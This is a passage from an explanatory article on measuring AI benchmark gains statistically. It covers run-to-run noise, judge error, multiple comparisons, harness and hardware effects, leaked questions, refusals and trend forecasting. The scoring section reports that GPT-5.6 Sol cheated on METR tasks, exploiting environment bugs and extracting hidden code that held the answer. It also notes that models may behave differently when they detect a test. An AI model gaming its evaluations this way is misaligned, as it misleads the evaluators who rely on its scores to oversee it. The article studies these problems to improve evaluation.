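More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. The balance between the terms can differ even when two tests have the same average score. In an example from NIST, models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on each table question were more consistent across runs, but they varied more from one question to another. More runs would therefore help more on the logic test, and more questions would help more on the table test.

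For paired comparisons, Wang found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions, so averaging over repeated runs makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% needs an 11-point gap to reach significance without pairing or repeats. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

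In the coding test, suppose each model's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of one point. Those two sources of run noise account for 1.41 points of the 1.66-point standard error, and variation between tasks accounts for the other 0.88 (the squares add up). An analyst could then choose among these designs:

| Tasks | Runs per model | Standard error of the gap | Smallest detectable difference |
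|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.66 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.08 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.88 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.74 points | 2.1 points |

Five runs of 500 tasks take about as much computing as one run of 2,500, so using new tasks is better if somebody has already written them. If not, the first few repeat runs are still useful. The analyst should average the five results for each task before calculating the standard error, because treating them as 2,500 separate tasks would make the score look more precise than it is.

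Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, at the median variation between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Their formula accounts only for variation between runs, so it tests only whether one agent is better on those particular 500 tasks. In the coding test, 36 runs would still leave 0.88 points of error from the choice of tasks, too much to show that a one-point gain extends to similar tasks. NIST likewise found pairs of models that differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not when the analysis treated those questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions.

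### Errors that more questions do not remove

Many tests use a second language model to judge the answers, and different judges give different grades. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculated standard errors that account for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than these corrected ones.

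The safety test covered 141 answers and three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding more questions does not correct for a judge who is lenient overall, and can make the result more misleading. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. With 2,000 comparisons graded by one judge using one prompt, nominal 95% intervals contained the average result across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion.

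Comparing two models cancels out any leniency the judge shows equally to both, but not a tendency to favour one model's style. If changing the judge typically moved the gap in the coding test by 1.5 points, the standard error would rise from 1.66 to 2.2, and the gap would again be only 1.8 standard errors. Averaging three judges would raise the gap to 2.1 standard errors. A test that grades code by running it avoids this problem, and Messing found much smaller corrections for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

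Published intervals can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of those tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, 4 have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

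### Many models and many benchmarks

At a 5% significance level, about one in twenty comparisons of equal models gives a false alarm. A leaderboard involves far more than twenty comparisons, because K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

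The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the six pairs would need a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. In the simulation, this brought the false-alarm rate down to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

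Mandujano Reyes also extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models at once:

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + noise

Like pairing, the question effect removes differences in difficulty that all the models share. The analyst then uses an F-test to check whether the models differ at all, and compares pairs only if they do. With two models, this is the same as the paired test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fit a related statistical model to 22 language models and three benchmarks. It produces narrower intervals than simple averages do if its additional assumptions hold.

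Correcting for multiple comparisons can change how models rank. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions and found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs, but only three remained significant after correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under a slightly different, equally defensible analysis. *evalci* reanalysed nine models' published MMLU scores and corrected for all 36 pairs. Even with 14,042 questions, it found no significant difference in three of the eight pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. A paired analysis might have found more differences, but it requires results for each question, and only total scores were public.

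For the coding test, the paired p-value is about 0.016. That is good evidence if the developer ran one benchmark. If the developer ran ten and publicized the one with the biggest gain, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 and the result does not meet it. Bonferroni is too strict when benchmarks overlap heavily. But the analyst still has to count every comparison the developer made, including unpublished ones, and outsiders rarely know that number.

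### Why record scores tend to fall back

Selection inflates the size of a result as well as its significance. The top score in a group usually belongs to a model that is both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. If K equally good models have independent chance errors with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average exceed the true one by:

expected excess = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

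Each Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. For ten models, the expected maximum is about 1.54, so with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the record will be about 2.3 points too high. If the winner is run again on the same tasks, its score will fall by that amount on average, although the model has not changed.

Developers can exploit chance variation by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. According to earlier research that Messing cites, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4, and only the top scorer's result became public. Messing estimates that testing 27 equally good variants would gain a developer about 10 points on the site's Elo scale if each variant received 3,464 human votes, the median at launch. If one language-model judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 41 points,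 because the judge's errors do not average out as the number of comparisons grows.

When models differ in true ability, an analyst can correct a high score by pulling it towards the group average:

expected true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of chance errors)

Suppose comparable models average 70%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the chance error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Reliability is 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, so the best estimate of the true score for a model that scored 76% is about 74%. This assumes that true scores and chance errors both roughly follow a bell curve. A real breakthrough would not fit that assumption, so the formula would pull its score too far toward the average.

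A confirmation run avoids the need to model how the claim was selected. The analyst uses the first results to choose a claim, then fixes the models, tasks, harness, number of runs and significance threshold before collecting new data. A single planned comparison needs no correction for the earlier ones. New tasks are better than a rerun of the old ones, because the original choice of tasks may also have favored the winner by chance.

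Kaplan (2026) used this approach in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to study whether further training makes models behave worse. On a preliminary set of questions covering seven kinds of misbehaviour, the overall score did not change, but the scores for two of the seven clearly did. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported results only from the new ones. The study also compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. Anyone with access to a model can run this check before trusting a difference between two models.

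The confirmation run also needs enough statistical power. If selection has inflated a true gap of 2.5 points to four, one run on 500 fresh coding tasks has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the true gap, so a failure to confirm would be only weak evidence that no gap exists. About 1,750 tasks would raise that chance to the usual 80%.

### Small test sets

Tests of dangerous abilities often have few tasks, because each one takes experts a long time to build. The usual formulas assume averages follow a bell curve, an assumption that fails when there are few tasks or nearly all the results are the same. If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the simple 95% interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval, one of several that *evalci* provides, runs from 76% to 99%. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the simple standard error is zero, which suggests certainty. The exact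 Clopper-Pearson interval shows the true success rate could be as high as 17%.

Paired comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that on 40 tasks the newer model alone solves seven and the older model alone solves one. Miller's paired formula gives a gap of 2.2 standard errors, which is past the usual threshold. McNemar's exact test uses only the eight tasks where the models disagree, and calculates how often eight coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as seven to one. This happens 7% of the time, so the result is not significant. *evalci* switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. With five or fewer, the result cannot reach the 5% level even if the same model wins every one.

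Rare behaviour causes the same difficulty in larger samples. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, that would be 4 and 9 misaligned answers. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time, so the apparent doubling would be weak evidence of a real change.

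### Showing that a score has not changed

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own model evaluations, checked developers' claims on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The difference is only 0.6 standard errors, so the rerun gives no reason to doubt Google's claim. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to 6.7 points, so the rerun doesn't show that the scores are equal either.

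The analyst uses an equivalence test to show that a score has not changed by an amount that matters. Before seeing the results, the analyst must choose a margin, the largest change that can be ignored. One test then checks that the change is above the negative margin, and another checks that it is below the positive margin. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between the two margins.

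Suppose a developer updates a model and its score on the 500 coding tasks moves from 72.0% to 72.4%, with a paired standard error of 1.66 points. The 90% interval for the difference is −2.3 to 3.1 points, which establishes equivalence within four points but not within three. An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore get either answer. Even if the update changed nothing, the analyst would need about 3,000 tasks for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within two points.

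With enough data, a change can be statistically significant and still negligible. On 20,000 tasks with the same rate of disagreement between versions, a one-point gain would be almost four standard errors from zero, but its 90% confidence interval would lie well within a two-point margin.

A test that finds no change shows this only for the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model was indistinguishable in behaviour from one trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. The same model's answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased when reasoning was switched off.

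## Checking whether the test changed instead of the model

A score difference that is too large to be due to chance can still come from a change in the test. Benchmarks keep their names for years while evaluators replace the software around the model, add tasks, fix scoring errors and move to new hardware. A new model's score and last year's published score may therefore come from different tests.

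### Running a reference model

An analyst can check for a change in the test in four steps:

1. List everything that differed between the two measurements.
2. Run a reference model, usually the older of the two, under the new conditions.
3. Subtract the reference model's change from the jump.
4. If several conditions changed, vary them one at a time to see which mattered.

Epoch AI describes what evaluators can set differently: the prompt, the sampling settings, the harness, the computing environment, the scoring and the service that runs the model. Some of these matter little. One open model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% when the prompt and temperature were changed, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. But changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

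The hosting service affects scores most for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI found that one host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Hosts also ran a newer model less well than established ones, and such bugs tend to disappear over time. A new open model's score can therefore rise in the weeks after release even though the model hasn't changed.

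Suppose an old model solved 40% of 500 tasks in an old harness, and a developer announces that its new model solves 70% in a new harness. The analyst runs the old model in the new harness and gets 45%. The harness seems to account for 5 of the 30 points and the model for the other 25. The analyst then makes a fourth run, with the new model in the old harness:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from new harness |
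|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| New model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gain from new model | 10 points | 25 points | |

The new model alone adds 10 points and the new harness alone adds 5. The remaining 15 appear only when the two are together, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = 70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15 points

Subtraction assigned all 15 points to the model. The new model is 25 points better in the new harness, but that doesn't mean the gain will be as large elsewhere. An analyst who measured the harness effect on the new model instead of the old one would credit 20 points to the harness and only 10 to the model. Interactions like this are likely when a harness offers something only the newer model can use well, or when the developer trained the model to work with that harness.

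Subtraction is even less reliable when the old model is no longer available and a third model must be the reference. If the third model gains 12 points from the new harness, subtracting that leaves 18 points for the new model, which isn't its advantage over the old model in either harness.

Interactions are also hard to measure. In the earlier coding test, the paired gap between two models had a standard error of 1.66 points. An interaction is the difference between two such gaps, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the errors in the two gaps were independent. The test could therefore reliably detect only interactions of about 6.6 points or more.

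### Hardware limits

In a coding test, an agent usually works inside a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks include compiling software and fitting statistical models, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down containers as soon as they exceeded the recommended resources, whereas the leaderboard's system let containers exceed them temporarily.

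Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01).

Raising the resource limit to three times the strict limit cut errors to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra resources had made the evaluation easier by letting agents install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests. An analyst therefore cannot correct a score just by adding back the crashed tasks.

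Resource limits can also change which model looks better. On one task, some models start by installing standard data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The 4-point gain in the invented coding test is above that threshold, but it is smaller than the 6-point difference between Anthropic's extreme configurations.

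### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with humans. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the day of its launch in September 2026.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

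The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. ARC Prize published the scores for each level, so an analyst can hold effort constant:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
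| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but 0.6 in the Provider Adapter harness, so there is no single figure for what the harness contributes. The low-effort score in the Standard harness is also half the score with no reasoning. That might be a real quirk or an unlucky run, and it's impossible to tell which from ARC Prize's results because each score comes from a single run.

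Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW had published the same comparison. Astra scores 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the gap between the models is 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a very large improvement.

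A full two-by-two comparison would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter harness on the same tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a close substitute. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between actions and summarized old material instead of deleting it.

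However, Astra's scores come from a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not fully publish. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, yet Sol did better on them, so an analyst cannot safely convert one score into the other. Sol's result still shows that part of Astra's 99.9% comes from settings that also help an older model.

An analyst should also keep a dated copy of every published score. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement of Astra after publishing it. One was Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure was measured at a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Anyone comparing Astra with Sol would have seen Astra's lead shrink after the edit.

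### The task set and the statistical model

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR estimates time horizons from a set of software tasks. In January 2026 it introduced a new version of the set, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model was the same.

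METR had changed two things at once. It expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also updated 53 others. At the same time it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, METR ran some models on the old tasks with the new software:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
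|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | Not run | 320 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For Opus 4.5, the new software seems to have lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks to have raised it by 50. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the new software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The software's effect therefore seems to depend on the tasks, but this could be due to chance because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for o3 on the old tasks with the new software runs from 39 to 150 minutes. Paired tests of five models on the old tasks gave a clearer result, with o3 and GPT-4o scoring significantly higher on the old software and the other three showing no significant difference.

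Under the new version of the test, METR's time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. An analyst who used only GPT-4 as the reference model would have concluded that the new test was much harder, and one who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that it was much easier. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and found that the estimates fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change also affects METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double.

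The statistical model can shift a result without any new runs. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, 2026, the calculation mistakenly included a penalty on β that made every curve a little too flat. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

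Strong models were more affected because they succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on how the curve extends to longer tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. With β = 0.9, it falls more slowly and reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours.

Because of this dependence, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes in the data, its estimated horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for those failures. Other reasonable choices of curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Using only private tasks lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

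Most of these alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But an analyst comparing two models measured months apart should recalculate both with the same tasks and formula. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can do much of this without rerunning the models.

### Scoring and cheating

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a success. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

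| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of capability. Its usual rule treats a model that cheats on a task as unable to solve it honestly, which may be false. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. That ability may be worrying in itself, but it is different from the ability to finish a long piece of work.

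Scoring an older model's runs in all three ways shows how much the comparison depends on the scoring rule. A model that never cheats gets the same horizon each time, and a wider spread means the rule matters more. METR believes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A model may behave differently, too, when it recognises that it is being tested.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so the conclusion is not fully independent of the developer.

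### Faulty and leaked questions

Rerunning an old model does little to correct for bad questions. A faulty test rejects correct solutions from both models, and the newer model may have seen answers in training that the older one did not.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Many tests required details the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so they rejected working solutions.

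About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, were faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. This could have been because models were approaching that limit, though it might have looked like a slowdown in AI progress.

Later scores went well beyond it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 model a score of 95% on the same benchmark. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. The answers may also have leaked into the model's training data.

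OpenAI found direct evidence that test material had leaked into other models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the software project added only later. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some problems. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

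OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

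The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model fails about 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete work, but by the lower count there are only about 30 of these. Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, and an analyst cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

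A better check is to rescore both models on only the valid questions, then on new questions written after both models' training ended. If the newer model's lead largely disappears on the new questions, leaked answers are a likely explanation.

### Refusals and substitute models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and noted the switch only in a separate log. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

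Evaluators therefore had to decide which product to measure. Suppose a model would solve 80% of tasks by itself, but safeguards divert a random 30% of tasks to a substitute that would solve 60%. The same model would score 80% without the safeguards, 74% with them if the substitute's answers count (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60), and 56% if every diverted task counts as a failure.

Vals AI's results for Fable 5 show how much the handling of refusals can change a score. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains fewer sensitive questions, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

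Anthropic said substitution happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. These figures are compatible because a benchmark may contain a much larger share of sensitive questions than ordinary use does.

Scoring only the tasks that the new model answered itself keeps the substitute's answers out of the score, but those tasks may be unusually easy or hard, so other models should be scored on the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, includes this comparison. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

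Refusals also depend on the harness. In one of LatchBio's biology tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Correcting Fable's scores based on Opus 5's refusals would therefore move them in the wrong direction.

Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic changed how one set of Fable 5's safeguards behaved and then revised the documentation, so tests run before and after that change measured different products under the same name. Evaluators should record the date of each run and report how many tasks the model refused or passed on.

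### How saturation hides a gain

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its attainable maximum that it can no longer separate them. Suppose an old model solves 490 of 500 tasks and a new one solves the same 490 and five more. The new model fails half as many tasks, but its score rises by only one point, from 98% to 99%. The models differ on only five tasks, which is too few for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

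Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter harness are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so someone who saw only those scores might think that reasoning effort makes almost no difference to the model. The Standard harness shows a difference of up to 45 points because its scores are not all close to the maximum.

Differences between models can disappear in the same way. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model with the official harness, about half of Astra's score. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source harness. If the claim is right, both models score at or near the maximum with enough help, and the test cannot show which is better under those conditions.

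Scores on a test with faulty questions may level off well below 100%, so a plateau at 80% does not prove that the remaining fifth of the work is too hard for the models. Scores on very long tasks can also mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Two models with estimates of 20 and 40 hours might therefore differ greatly in capability or hardly at all.

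An analyst who suspects saturation can look for harder tasks or a second measure that has not reached its limit. In ARC-AGI-3, that measure could be the number of actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, so action counts could still distinguish it from another model that completes every level.

### When a better harness is a real change

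A better harness can let users do more with the same model, so whether to count the gain depends on what the analyst wants to know. To judge whether models themselves are improving faster, analysts should run every model in the same harness. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to judge what users can do today, even though differences between these products make models harder to compare.

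The gain also has to carry over to other work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user, as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet this standard because any developer can turn them on. A harness written to solve ARC-AGI-3 puzzles might raise the score just as much without helping with other tasks, and running it on an unrelated test could show whether the gain carries over.

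The cost also changed with the harness. At high reasoning effort, Astra's run cost $40,705 in the Standard harness and $18,817 in the Provider Adapter harness. Halving the price of a difficult task lets more people afford it, including those with harmful aims.

Chollet's rule may be too strict for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can build a harness for one purpose. A safety test with a minimal harness can understate the risk, and a later improvement in the harness raises the risk from models that have already passed. Evaluators would need to retest those models, especially open-weight ones, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them.

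## Judging whether a new model departs from the trend

When neither chance nor a change in the test can explain a higher score, the new model is probably better than the old one. But AI models have been improving for years. In Epoch AI's table of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, 13 models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. Journalists could have called each of them the most capable model yet even if progress never sped up. A new model departs from the trend if its score is outside the range predicted from earlier models' scores.

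### Comparing a record with its forecast

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose which models belong in the series, such as those that set a record on release, and fit a straight line to the ones that came before the new model.
2. Extend the line to the new model's release date and subtract the predicted score from the actual one.
3. Calculate a prediction interval, the range where the next model would usually fall if nothing had changed.
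4. Divide the excess by the slope of the line to find how far ahead of schedule the model is.

For a straight line, the standard error of a prediction is:

SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line, n is the number of earlier models, t₀ is the new release date and t̄ is the average of the earlier dates. The 1 allows for the new model's own scatter. The other two terms allow for error in the line, which grows as the analyst extends the line further into the future.

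GPT-6 Astra is a good test case. Epoch AI's 13 records rise by 14.2 points a year on its capability index, with a scatter of about 1.2 points around the trend line. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for Astra's launch on September 3, 2026, with a standard error of 1.35 points and a 90% interval from 162.9 to 167.7. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Astra's score as 166, which was the highest at the time but only 0.7 points above the line, or less than three weeks of progress at the trend rate. Epoch AI's own interval is wider, from 162.0 to 170.8, because it also allows for errors in the earlier models' scores.

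A common mistake is to use the confidence interval for the line itself, which is only about half as wide as the prediction interval. It shows where the average of many models would fall, and individual models often land outside it. Another mistake is to include the new model in the fit, which moves the line towards that model. With eight evenly spaced earlier models, this would shrink an apparent excess of 5.8 points to about 3.8.

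Even if the trend never changes, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of a dozen new models will land above its 95% prediction interval.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A trend needs a scale that works for both old and new models, but Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks become saturated within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

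expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of results, so a model can get a capability score even if it wasn't tested on most of the benchmarks. The estimate doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise of the index over time comes from the benchmark results rather than from an assumption in the method.

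Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The scale's units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Converting a model's excess over the trend into months removes the units, because doubling every distance on the scale would double both the excess and the slope it is divided by.

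Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of one lucky result and lets the series continue after one test saturates, but the index still needs some hard tests. On ARC-AGI, an improvement from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while one from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3, or almost three months of progress at the recent rate. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 99% measures capability about five times less precisely than a score of 50%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

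The index also cannot correct an error that affects most of its benchmarks. If developers train their models on the kinds of question used in benchmarks, or if test answers leak widely, the combined score rises too. A single number can also hide a jump in one skill, such as cybersecurity, or combine gains in one area with losses in another.

Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.06 in the data from September 2026. An analyst should take every score in a trend from the same edition of the index.

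### Claude Mythos Preview against earlier Claude models

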